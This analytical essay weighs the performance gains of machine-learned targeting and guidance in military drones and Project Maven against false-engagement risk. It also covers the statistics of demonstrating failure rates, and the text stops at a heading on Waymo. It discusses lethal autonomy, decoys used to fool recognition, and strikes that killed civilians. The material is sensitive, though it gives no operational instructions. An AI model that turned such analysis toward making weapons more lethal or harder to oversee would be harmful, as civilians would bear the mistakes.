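# Learned components in military autonomy: weighing performance gains against the risk of costly mistakes

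## What learned components are and why their failure rates are hard to know

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer adjusts a program's internal numbers until the program does well on a large set of examples. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from this process, while the rest of the software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Armed forces use learned components to recognise vehicles in camera images, steer aircraft without satellite navigation and extract intelligence from sound and text. These components can do some jobs better than older software or human operators, but they also make mistakes that are hard to predict, and in a weapon some of those mistakes kill people. An armed force that wants the performance therefore has to decide how much assurance to ask for, meaning the evidence and argument that justify confidence that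 a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Airlines, carmakers and hospitals face the same decision, often with better data.

### A drone that finishes its own flight

Much of the fighting in Ukraine depends on small drones that pilots steer by video from an onboard camera. The video and steering commands travel by radio, which both sides jam. A former drone operator cited in HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* says pilots often lose the signal just before impact. An ordinary drone that loses its signal "will crash uselessly into the countryside", according to Breaking Defense (2025).

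The Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law sells a drone that can fly the last 500 metres to its target without a pilot, so jamming matters much less over that stretch. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test in which a pilot steered one by hand towards a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. The pilot selected the car and, once the monitor showed that the drone had locked on, let go of the control stick. The drone flew the rest of the way itself. Its onboard computer runs a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple arithmetic, which learned from hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects.

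An army deciding whether to buy such a drone would weigh its gain over the human baseline against its failure rate. The human baseline is the performance and error rate of people doing the same task under the same conditions. The gain looks large for drones of this type. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that success rates rise from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The failure rate is how often the component does something unacceptable, per use, per hour or per mile. Failures per launch is the natural measure for a drone that flies once, while failures per hour makes more sense for a sentry gun that stays switched on for a month.

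A failure rate means little unless we know the system's operational design domain, which is the set of places, weather, targets and enemy behaviour its makers designed and tested it for. Some failures are also far worse than others. If a weapon's lock slips from a military truck to the ambulance behind it, the result is a false engagement, an attack on something that was not a lawful or intended target, such as civilians or friendly forces.

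### Software that nobody wrote line by line

The drone also contains plenty of ordinary software. The code that keeps it level in the wind is written to meet a requirement, for instance that the drone must recover from a gust within half a second, and an engineer can check the code against that requirement line by line. No one can write the equivalent requirement for "recognise a tank", because a tank can be side-on, half behind a hedge, covered in branches or on fire. Developers instead collect pictures, label the ones that contain tanks, and let the training process adjust the network's numbers until its labels match theirs. The result is a very long list of numbers, and a reviewer cannot tell from reading it what the drone will do over a snowy field.

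Training examples therefore define a learned component's behaviour, as a specification does for other software, and the component can fail in situations the examples leave out. The Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall trained the software of an interceptor drone on more than 10,000 videos of interceptions of Shaheds, the explosive drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. The journalist Varenikova reports in *Ucrania usa la IA para derribar drones de Rusia* that SkyFall also flies against replicas but could never launch enough decoys to train the system fully, so only the war supplies that much data. CSIS found that many Ukrainian firms instead train small models on small datasets, because these models run on cheap chips and developers can retrain them quickly. Small datasets presumably cover fewer situations.

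A learned component's errors also look just like its correct answers. For each camera frame, a typical recogniser returns a box around an object, a label and a score. If it mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle, the output has the same form, and the score may be high. A military analyst quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says this happens because the software compares the camera image with stored examples and steers towards the match, without understanding the situation as an operator would. Hand-written software can also fail silently, but once someone notices the fault, an engineer can usually trace it to particular lines and correct them. Retraining a network on the tractor pictures will probably fix that mistake, but it may also change the network's answers on pictures it used to get right.

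Learned components can also fail on inputs unlike anything in their training data. The US National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), which covers the Department of the Air Force (DAF), calls it a certainty that deployed models will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. A person who sees a strange vehicle tends to hesitate, but a recogniser with no "none of these" answer picks the nearest category it has. The enemy also has good reason to create unfamiliar inputs on purpose. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that defenders in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the image recognition on Russian drones. It is unclear how well such tricks work. The CSIS study credits AI software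 with seeing through decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but it also lists camouflaged targets among the problems that have slowed deployment. Both can be true, because the result can depend on whether that particular camouflage was in the training data.

### Why testing does not settle the number

Testers of ordinary weapons rely heavily on theory to fill the gaps between tests. If an aircraft flies safely at 300 knots and at 400, aerodynamics gives them good reason to believe it will fly safely at 350. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the Pentagon's Office of Developmental Test, Evaluation and Assessment, explains that this approach breaks down for machine learning because small changes in the input often produce chaotic changes in the output, and no underlying theory lets testers interpolate between the points they tried. A recogniser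 that finds a tank at noon and at dusk might miss it at four o'clock.

Testers can show the component a large sample of cases that it never saw in training and count the errors. This gives a reliable average, but only for the mix of cases in the sample. In an invented example, a recogniser locks on to the wrong object once in 1,000 launches in clear air and once in 20 in fog. If 2 percent of launches happen in fog, the overall rate is about 2 in 1,000. In a season when 30 percent of launches happen in fog, the same drone with the same software has a rate of about 16 in 1,000. A single failure rate therefore depends on a forecast of the weather, the terrain and the enemy as well as on measurements of the component.

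Combat supplies some of the missing evidence, but a drone with a learned final approach is most useful when jamming has cut the video link and its pilot cannot see what it hits. Unless a second drone is watching, the pilot may be unable to tell a false engagement from a hit on the intended target. The National Academies committee wanted platforms to record their sensor data and send it back for retraining, but acknowledged that commercial tools for doing this are designed for a constant, fast data connection, which units at the front will often not have.

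A component can also score well in a system that performs badly. Developers working on Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for applying image recognition to surveillance footage, cut the time needed to evaluate a new model from months to hours by running it automatically against test data they had held back. But the committee found that such tools check a model's accuracy in isolation and do not yet test what happens once the model is part of a larger system.

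### Autonomy is a different question

Arguments about military AI often confuse learning with autonomy. Autonomy is about who or what makes decisions while the system is operating, whereas learning is about how the software was made. A system can have either one without the other.

A warship's radar-guided defence gun can be autonomous without any learning. The radar measures the speed and heading of an incoming object, and written rules determine whether the gun fires, since a missile may arrive too fast for a sailor to respond. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and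 attack enemy radar transmitters by the early 1990s, was arguably such a system. A Harpy can hit the wrong radar, but a radar signal is a much simpler cue than a photograph, and engineers can say fairly precisely beforehand what will trigger an attack.

Software that sorts surveillance images is the reverse case, learned but not autonomous. It flags a possible launcher, and an analyst decides what to do about it. The Pentagon says its current AI tools likewise do not select or strike targets autonomously, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The same article reports that revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them.

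With The Fourth Law's drone, a person chooses the target and a learned component flies the last stretch. A programmer in Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, calls this "task-level autonomy". Russia's V2U drone reportedly goes further and uses AI to find, choose and attack a target with no operator involved.

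Commanders can change a weapon's autonomy without changing its software. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones from the American company Anduril, which can carry out a whole mission alone, although Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. If that rule were withdrawn, the drone would become an autonomous weapon. Its recogniser would make the same errors, but no operator would have a chance to catch them before an attack.

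### Mistakes and what they cost

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had sent it towards a particular petrol station, and onboard software that had learned to recognise objects such as propane tanks chose the final aim point, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which summarises a *New York Times* investigation. Tom's Hardware adds that the drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The recogniser may well have found what its makers trained it to find, and testing it on ten thousand photographs of propane tanks would not have measured the risk of hitting a building in flight.

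The most ordinary mistake is missing a target, which wastes a munition and leaves the target free to fight on. How bad that is depends on the job. An attack drone that misses a truck can try again the next day, but an interceptor that misses a Shahed drone may let it reach a block of flats. Losing the vehicle itself matters little if it is a small drone its owners consider expendable, but it is a disaster if it is an aircraft with a crew.

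The people harmed by a false engagement are usually not the ones who chose to use the weapon. The harm is irreversible, the engagement may break the law of war, and if the victims are friendly troops, it can make a unit unwilling to use the system at all. Long flights without contact increase the risk. One expert interviewed by UNN gave the example of a drone that has to fly 200 kilometres alone, develops an error on the way and threatens its own side or civilians.

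The risk of unintended escalation is the hardest to estimate. A drone might stray over a border and strike a country that was not in the war, or a ship's automatic defences might shoot down a reconnaissance aircraft during a tense week, causing a crisis that neither government chose. Firing ranges can't reproduce these situations. Misses happen often enough in testing to be counted, but an event that might start a war may never occur there, and its absence is weak evidence about how often it would happen in use.

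Reducing one kind of mistake tends to increase another. Developers can set a recogniser to act only on very high scores, which will cut false engagements but let more real targets escape. A weapon that never fired would harm no civilians, but it would be useless. The Pentagon's directive reflects this trade-off by defining minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission. A single failure rate that combines missed targets with civilian deaths doesn't help determine that level.

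### The acceptance decision

An armed force considering a learned component in effect works through a series of steps. It estimates the gain over the human baseline. It estimates the failure rate for each kind of mistake that matters, mostly through test and evaluation (the military's formal process for measuring whether a system works and is safe enough to field) and partly from design rules and mathematical proof. It adds safeguards, which may be technical, such as a run-time monitor (simpler, separately checked software that overrides the learned component when it is about to break a limit), or human, such as an operator who can call off an attack. Someone then chooses a tolerable rate for the remaining mistakes. Approval follows, including risk acceptance, in which a named official formally agrees to field the system despite its remaining risk. The force then monitors the component in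 use and may return to any earlier step because of what it learns. Few programmes follow these steps strictly in order. The Pentagon's Office of Developmental Test, Evaluation and Assessment expects the testing of such systems to continue after fielding, so the official will often accept the risk before the failure rate has been fully measured.

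## How much better learned components perform

Officials accept the risk of costly mistakes from a learned component because they expect it to outperform human operators or simpler software. If someone tests the component on a range but measures the operators at the front, the difference in results reflects both the software and the setting. A fair comparison needs similar targets, weather and jamming, and pilots with similar training.

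Civilian developers can measure the gains from learned components more easily. The robotaxi company Waymo, for example, can compare its crashes per mile with those of human drivers in the same cities. Units at war rarely fly half their missions without the learned component to get a clean comparison, so most military figures combine data that different people collected for different reasons.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

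Terminal guidance software, such as The Fourth Law's, flies a drone over the last stretch to its target. On small Ukrainian drones that stretch is 100 to 1,000 metres long, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*. Manual flights tend to go wrong there. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, and CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds. A lorry moving at 40 km/h covers about 22 metres in two seconds, so the pilot is often steering at a place the lorry has already left. A drone that locks on from 500 metres has its target before it reaches the jamming, and its onboard computer doesn't have to wait for a radio link.

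The best-known estimate of the gain, a rise in the success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, comes from Kateryna Bondar's CSIS study. The figures are based on interviews, and Bondar notes that several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on them. Some of those companies presumably sell guidance modules. Success is also defined fairly loosely. Drone operators speak of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning the drone will probably hit the tank or trench but may miss the spot where it would do the most damage, so a tank counted as hit may still be able to drive away.

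If each drone hits its target with probability *p*, one hit takes 1/*p* drones on average. A commander who wants to be fairly sure of a hit has to send more. A 90 percent chance of at least one hit takes *n* drones, where *n* is the smallest whole number for which 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* is at least 0.9.

| Who flies the last stretch | Hit rate (CSIS interviews) | Average launches per hit | Launches for a 90% chance of a hit |
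|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, most missions | 10–15% | 7–10 | 15–22 |
| Highly skilled pilot | 30–50% | 2–3.3 | 4–7 |
| Software | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 | 2 |

Bondar's own conversion, one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, matches the top and bottom rows. The last column assumes that launches are independent, which makes manual piloting look better than it is. Drones sent at the same target on the same afternoon face the same jammer, so after nine failures the tenth is more likely to fail too.

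The size of the gain depends heavily on which of the first two rows is the baseline. Guidance improves the hit rate roughly five- to eightfold over the 10 to 15 percent that operators reported for most missions with cheap drones. (Bondar's summary gives three to four times, which fits a baseline close to 20 percent.) Compared with highly skilled pilots, the improvement is between 1.4 and 2.7 times, or about twofold if we take the middle of each range.

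The right baseline depends on who would otherwise be flying. Ukraine is short of people, and Bondar reports that soldiers can learn the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, while flying by hand takes extensive practice. For a brigade whose alternative is a tired conscript with two weeks' experience, the low baseline is the right one. But good units often get new equipment first. If the pilots behind the 70 to 80 percent figure were already better than average, part of the difference is due to their skill, and the fair comparison is the 30 to 50 percent that such pilots achieve by hand.

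The dispute over the baseline hardly matters on cost alone. The Fourth Law told CSIS that its guidance module costs around $50 to $100. Suppose the drone itself costs $500. A $100 module then makes each launch 20 percent more expensive, so it pays for itself if it raises the hit rate by more than a fifth, for example from 50 to 61 percent. Even the smallest gain in the table is larger than that. The baseline matters much more when judging how many mistakes the gain is worth, because a twofold improvement can justify far fewer mistakes than an eightfold one.

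Success rates can also mislead when they are counted per lock-on rather than per launch. Guidance starts working only once the drone is within sight of its target, so the rate per lock-on will be higher. If 60 of 100 drones lock on and three quarters of those hit, the maker can truthfully advertise 75 percent while the unit that launched them sees 45 percent. A force comparing guided with manual drones has to use the rate per launch for both.

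Manufacturers tend to report a system's best performance. ZIR System, which makes an add-on kit for strike drones, gives a lock-on distance of 1 km, a precision of roughly 90 cm and a top target speed of 64 km/h. Drone makers told CSIS that another popular module, the VGI-9, can strike vehicles moving at up to 80 km/h. A buyer can't work out a hit rate from these figures without knowing how often the systems perform that well.

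*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), published by the Institute for the Study of War three months after Bondar's account, was much more cautious. It concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used such drones at scale by early June 2025. One Ukrainian manufacturer, who had tested drones with machine vision for almost two years, called the technology "raw" and said that it worked "mediocrely" on the small drones used along the front. Units struggled to get these drones within range of a target, the software had trouble following moving vehicles, and the cameras could not recognise a target from 500 metres. The manufacturer was happier with guidance on longer-range fixed-wing drones. The institute also described combat footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and struck a pile of debris.

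CSIS, by contrast, gave an average recognition range of 1 km in combat. Both accounts rest on what people in the industry told researchers, and they may describe different products. Ukrainian firms were building dozens of modules with different cameras and chips, so an enthusiastic user of the best one and a frustrated developer of another could both have been accurate. Still, the institute's assessment makes it doubtful that a typical unit could expect 70 to 80 percent in the spring of 2025.

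The same assessment reports that while machine vision was still unreliable, Russian and then Ukrainian developers turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. The cable carries the video and commands, so jamming doesn't affect it, and the pilot keeps control until impact without any learned component. If learned guidance gets much of its advantage from defeating jammers, an army should also compare it with the cable, which may already have removed some of that advantage. A cable has its own drawbacks, though, and doesn't help a pilot with poor aim.

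### Trials under one set of rules

Ukraine ran a better-controlled test in September 2026, which its Ministry of Defence describes in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* (Brave1 is the state's defence innovation cluster). Drones from seven companies had to fly two kilometres, detect and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each team needed two hits in up to three attempts. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their systems for procurement.

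This is a real advance on 2025, because the trial required recognition at 500 metres and pursuit of a moving vehicle, the two abilities the manufacturer had found missing. The ministry called it the first large-scale test of the technology with a single scenario and clear criteria.

The test result fits Bondar's hit rate of 70 to 80 percent quite well for the group as a whole. A drone that hits with probability *p* passes a two-out-of-three test with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which is 84 percent at a hit rate of 75 percent. About six of the seven makers should then pass, and six did. If all seven drones had hit only half the time, the chance of six or more passing would have been about 6 percent. The result is much weaker evidence about any one maker, because a drone that hits half the time still has an even chance of passing.

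The ministry doesn't mention jamming or decoys in the scenario, and it doesn't report any manual pilots flying the same course. Without manual pilots for comparison, the trial gives a hit rate but doesn't show how much the learned component improves performance. Adding a few pilots, some experienced and some newly trained, would have been inexpensive and done much to settle the dispute over the baseline.

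The ministry also announced that successful strikes using AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of the year, but it gave neither the starting number nor the number of launches. Launching ten times as many guided drones could explain the increase even if the drones were no better than before, and supply was certainly growing from a low base. Of nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine contracted for in 2024, the CSIS study could identify only about 10,000 with AI guidance, though Bondar cautioned that the true total might be much higher.

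If guidance makes half of a fixed stock of drones three to four times as likely to hit, total hits rise by a factor of 2 to 2.5. Breaking Defense reckoned that killing power would easily rise twelvefold, based on Bondar's estimate that the Ukrainian military wanted guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. A twelvefold increase would also require several times as many drones and enough targets for them.

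### Recognising targets in imagery

Image recognition for intelligence analysts has a longer public record, most of it about Project Maven. Early reports were positive. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80 percent accuracy a week into combat trials.

The journalist Katrina Manson gives a less favorable account of those years in her 2026 book *Project Maven*. Special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of the book. After a contractor helped them adjust it, they began to find it occasionally useful, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Manson says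 part of the trouble was that the software analyzed each video frame separately, so its markers flickered on and off and distracted the people watching.

The 80 percent and the "more than half wrong" could both be correct, because a recogniser's accuracy can mean its recall, the share of real objects it finds, or its precision, the share of its detections that are right. Suppose a day's footage contains 100 real vehicles. A recogniser that finds 80 of them has a recall of 80 percent, but if it also marks 120 rocks and sheds as vehicles, its precision is 40 percent. An analyst would then spend most of the reviewing time dismissing false detections. Any gain stated as a single accuracy figure is ambiguous until we know which of the two it measures.

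The direct comparison with people dates from 2024, when press reports put analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps at 84 percent correct identifications and Maven at about 60 percent. Engineers have since retrained the algorithms many times, so the figures are out of date, but they show that a force may adopt a learned component that performs worse than people. The same component could also do much better or worse elsewhere. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that models with success rates of 70 percent in Afghanistan fell to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

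A recogniser that performs worse than analysts can still be useful because it is fast and makes different mistakes. During a live raid in Somalia, Maven's software detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. If we read the 2024 figures of 84 percent for analysts and 60 percent for the software as recall, and assume that the two miss objects independently, together they would miss only 16 percent of 40 percent, or about 6 percent of objects. That assumption is generous, since fog hides a tank from both. Combining them would also add the software's false alarms. A buyer needs to compare analysts using Maven with the same analysts working without it, and the 2024 figures don't provide that comparison.

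The numbers officials and reporters have given since then mostly measure volume. The 18th Airborne Corps passed 267 potential targets to Ukraine on its busiest day, according to Kraus. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports that the Maven Smart System, the software platform that grew out of the project, could process around 1,000 targets a day before engineers added large language models and 5,000 afterwards. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes this as a tenfold increase over what was possible before the platform.

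A gain in throughput this large has military value when a launcher may drive off within minutes. But accuracy can fall as throughput rises, and even a constant error rate would produce more wrong targets. If, say, 2 percent of targets were wrong, going from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day would raise the number of wrong ones from 20 to 100, unless people caught them, and they would have less time to do so. GZERO Media describes an artillery targeter, sceptical at first, who ended up clicking "accept" again and again with little idea why the software had flagged each target.

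Recognition is harder on board a drone than at an analyst's desk because the chip is small and the camera moves. Manson said in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, that automatic target recognition had not been successful on the autonomous drones the Pentagon was developing. Algorithms trained on many images of Chinese vessels could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. On small drone boats, sea spray on the lens occasionally broke the tracking, and the engineers struggled to fit the software to different manufacturers' drones. Her account is consistent with Ukraine's six passes, because the Ukrainian software had to keep tracking one vehicle over a short final run, whereas the Pentagon wanted a drone to find the right ship by itself.

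### What field figures leave out

Combat figures measure performance in real use, but they are incomplete because the units that recorded them were busy fighting. The gaps tend to make the learned component look better than it is.

Lost drones are the most obvious gap in the data. Suppose a unit launches 100 guided drones, sees 60 hits and 20 misses, and never learns what happened to the other 20 because the video link died. The success rate is 75 percent (60 out of 80) if the unit leaves those 20 out, but 60 percent if they all missed. Terminal guidance makes this problem worse than it was for manual drones, where pilots could safely record a lost link as a failure, because a guided drone can still hit its target after the link dies.

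The choice of targets can distort the comparison even more. Software locks on most easily to a large vehicle in the open, and the VGI-9 does best against big targets like tanks and artillery. Pilots will sensibly use it there and fly by hand against a dugout under trees. Here is an invented case:

- Against vehicles in the open, pilots hit 60 percent of the time and software 80 percent.
- Against hidden positions, pilots hit 10 percent and software 15 percent.
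- A fifth of the manual flights go to vehicles in the open, but nine tenths of the guided ones do.

The manual drones then hit 20 percent of the time overall and the guided ones 73.5 percent. The software improves the hit rate by only a third to a half on either kind of target, but the overall figures suggest a more than threefold gain, almost exactly what Bondar reports. Selection can also have the opposite effect. If units save their guided drones for the sectors with the heaviest jamming, the raw figures will understate the gain. Determining which effect is larger would require a record of the target and conditions for each launch.

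A manual drone that loses its signal usually falls into a field, whereas a guided one keeps flying towards whatever it has locked on to, so a larger share of its failures may be false engagements, meaning strikes on the wrong thing. If, hypothetically, 1 in 100 manual failures and 1 in 10 guided failures were false engagements, then with hit rates of 15 and 75 percent, 100 manual launches would produce 0.85 false engagements and 100 guided launches would produce 2.5. For every 100 hits, however, there would be about 5.7 false engagements with manual drones and 3.3 with guided ones. An army that switched to guided drones would therefore roughly triple its false engagements if it launched as many drones as before, but reduce them by about 40 percent if it stopped after hitting the same number of targets. Calculating the real effect requires data on how often failures become false engagements,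 as well as hit rates.

Supporters of military AI argue that it will reduce such mistakes. Kraus quotes a member of the Maven team who insisted that "the machine can't be worse than a human", and another who blamed delays to Maven for a US drone strike that killed ten civilians during the withdrawal from Kabul. Better recognition might have prevented that strike, but neither man gave a count of false engagements with and without the software.

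*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined the early use of the Maven software in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. Civilian harm rose after the software arrived, but more strikes or looser rules could have caused the rise, and the number of US strikes that Maven aided is still classified. In one public case, during the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven flagged a vehicle that human watchers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, a farm labourer named Barakat, who said they were driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon has never released the results of a second review.

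## How much testing a claimed failure rate needs

An army that has no count of false engagements from combat can try to measure them on a test range. The number of launches needed depends mostly on how rare the mistake is claimed to be.

### The rule of three

Suppose the army will accept a guided drone that makes fewer than one false engagement per 1,000 launches. A drone whose real rate was exactly 1 in 1,000 would complete 100 test launches without a false engagement about 90 percent of the time, so that result is almost no evidence that a drone meets the requirement. It would complete 1,000 launches without one about 37 percent of the time, and 2,995 only 5 percent of the time. After 2,995 launches with no false engagements, 1 in 1,000 is the 95 percent upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at that confidence.

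In general, the same calculation shows with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n* after *n* launches without a failure. If each launch fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean launches is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

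The 95 percent confidence figure means that a drone with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would have failed the test at least 95 percent of the time. It is not the probability that this drone is better than 1 in 1,000, which also depends on how likely that was before testing. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the two differ radically.

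If one launch fails during the test, the testers need about 4,700 launches in total, so that a drone with a 1-in-1,000 failure rate has only a 5 percent chance of failing at most once. If two fail, they need about 6,300. The testers also have to fix the plan in advance. If they intend to stop at 2,995 launches but continue to 4,700 whenever one failure turns up, a drone that fails at a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 gets two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises from 5 percent to about 7.6 percent.

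A drone that meets the requirement can still fail the test. If its real rate is 1 in 3,000, a third of the allowed rate, it has about a 63 percent chance of at least one false engagement in 2,995 launches. To have a 95 percent chance of none, it would need a real rate of about 1 in 58,000.

### From drones to airliners

Industry has used the same arithmetic for decades. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the hours of failure-free operation needed to demonstrate each level at 95 percent confidence. The table adds civil aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, one per billion hours, and converts the hours into years for a single unit running continuously.

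| Level | Limit per use | Clean uses needed | Limit per hour | Clean hours needed | Years for one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 340 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,000 |
| Civil aviation, catastrophic failure | – | – | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 340,000 |

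A strike drone belongs in the per-use columns and a sentry gun in the per-hour columns. Ladkin points out that the standard's numerical targets apply to whole safety functions, including hardware, and that it has no explicit numerical requirements for software.

The requirement of no more than one failure per billion hours is so strict because airline fleets are large. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years at that rate would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They thought the requirement was reasonable, but that nobody could show that complex software met it by any means then available.

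Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The first failure would take 1.14 million years on average to appear when testing a single copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. Reliably distinguishing such a system from one ten times worse takes three failures, so the 10,000 copies would have to run for 342 years.

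### Why fixing faults and adding copies do not close the gap

Engineers usually run a product until it fails, fix the cause and run it again, so the time between failures grows. A reliability growth model fits a curve to those times and predicts how reliable the latest version is, which should take less testing than starting from scratch with that version.

Testing software and fixing the faults found works for modest reliability targets, but the gains shrink as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini applied a reliability model to test data from a command and control system. The estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units of running time after 40 failures and 1,054 after 130. Between those points, total testing grew almost twelvefold, while reliability improved less than fourfold. Early testing catches the faults that cause frequent failures. The many faults that remain rarely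 cause failures, so removing any one of them barely changes the failure rate. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli extrapolated the reliability growth curves of six experimental programs to one failure per billion hours. Even if each program handled only one input a minute in operation and testers could feed it inputs a thousand times faster, finding the last bug would take 19 to 66 years. Real control software handles far more inputs per minute, so testing it would take tens or hundreds of thousands of years.

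Most growth models also assume that every fix works. Littlewood and Strigini considered this a serious gap for safety-critical software, because a bad fix can make the software worse by any amount. Learned components are more exposed to this risk because they are usually fixed by retraining. Zhao and colleagues make a similar objection to inferring the safety of self-driving cars from the falling rate at which human drivers take over. A model fitted to that trend can't show that the latest update was bad until the next failure occurs.

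Redundancy looks more promising. Three teams each write a version of the same program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is roughly one system failure per 100 million hours. Nobody could measure that rate directly, but testers can measure each version's failure rate and calculate the system's rate from those.

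That estimate depends on failures being independent. In the experiment Butler and Finelli rely on, Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran a million inputs through them. The versions failed together far more often than independence predicts, presumably because the same inputs were hard for all the programmers. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the system in the example could fail anywhere between never and about once per 100 hours. Testing can't show where in that range it lies, because shared failures rare enough to be acceptable are too rare to observe. Two recognisers trained on the same combat footage are probably no more independent than programs written by separate teams, and may well be less so.

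Computers have become much faster since these papers appeared. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can now run very long tests on emulators, but the emulator and the program that checks its output may themselves be wrong. They also reject a common reading of their work, that testing can never support a claimed failure rate below one in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence it is practical to collect.

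### What the rule assumes and what war does to it

The 3/*n* rule holds only if the trials are independent, they are drawn from the same distribution as real use, and testers notice every failure. Ladkin treats these as conditions to prove, because small violations can ruin the result. He describes software whose developer assured the assessors that it had been deliberately designed not to depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Tests in an unjammed laboratory would not have revealed this, however many were run.

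Launches on a test range are often not independent, even with no enemy involved. Suppose the 3,000 clean launches took place over 30 days, 100 a day. If the recogniser's mistakes depended entirely on the day's light and weather, the testers would have only 30 independent trials, and the bound would be 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent. A weaker correlation also raises the bound substantially. Survey statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the size of each batch and *r* is the correlation within it. With batches of 100 and a correlation of only 0.1, 3,000 launches count as about 275, and the bound is about 1.1 percent.

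In war the correlation can be much stronger. Every copy of a drone carries the same network, so a decoy that draws one to the wrong object will probably draw the next one too. An enemy who discovers this will put up more decoys, and failures that would have been spread over a year then happen in one week on one stretch of front.

The enemy also changes which situations the drone meets. Suppose that one launch in 50 runs into something never staged at the test range, such as a new kind of camouflage beside a line of refugees' cars, and that the component picks the wrong object in a fifth of those cases. Its failure rate in combat is at least 4 in 1,000, even if the testers recorded thousands of launches without a mistake. Testers can try to reproduce the expected mix of targets and weather, but predicting an opponent's choices is a different kind of problem. The next section covers models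 and battlefields that change after the test.

If observers catch only half of the false engagements, 3,000 launches without a recorded one support a bound of 1 in 500, instead of the 1 in 1,000 they would support if observers caught every one. Observers can inspect every target on a test range, but in combat the video link is often dead, and they may catch far fewer than half.

### What Waymo's miles can and cannot show

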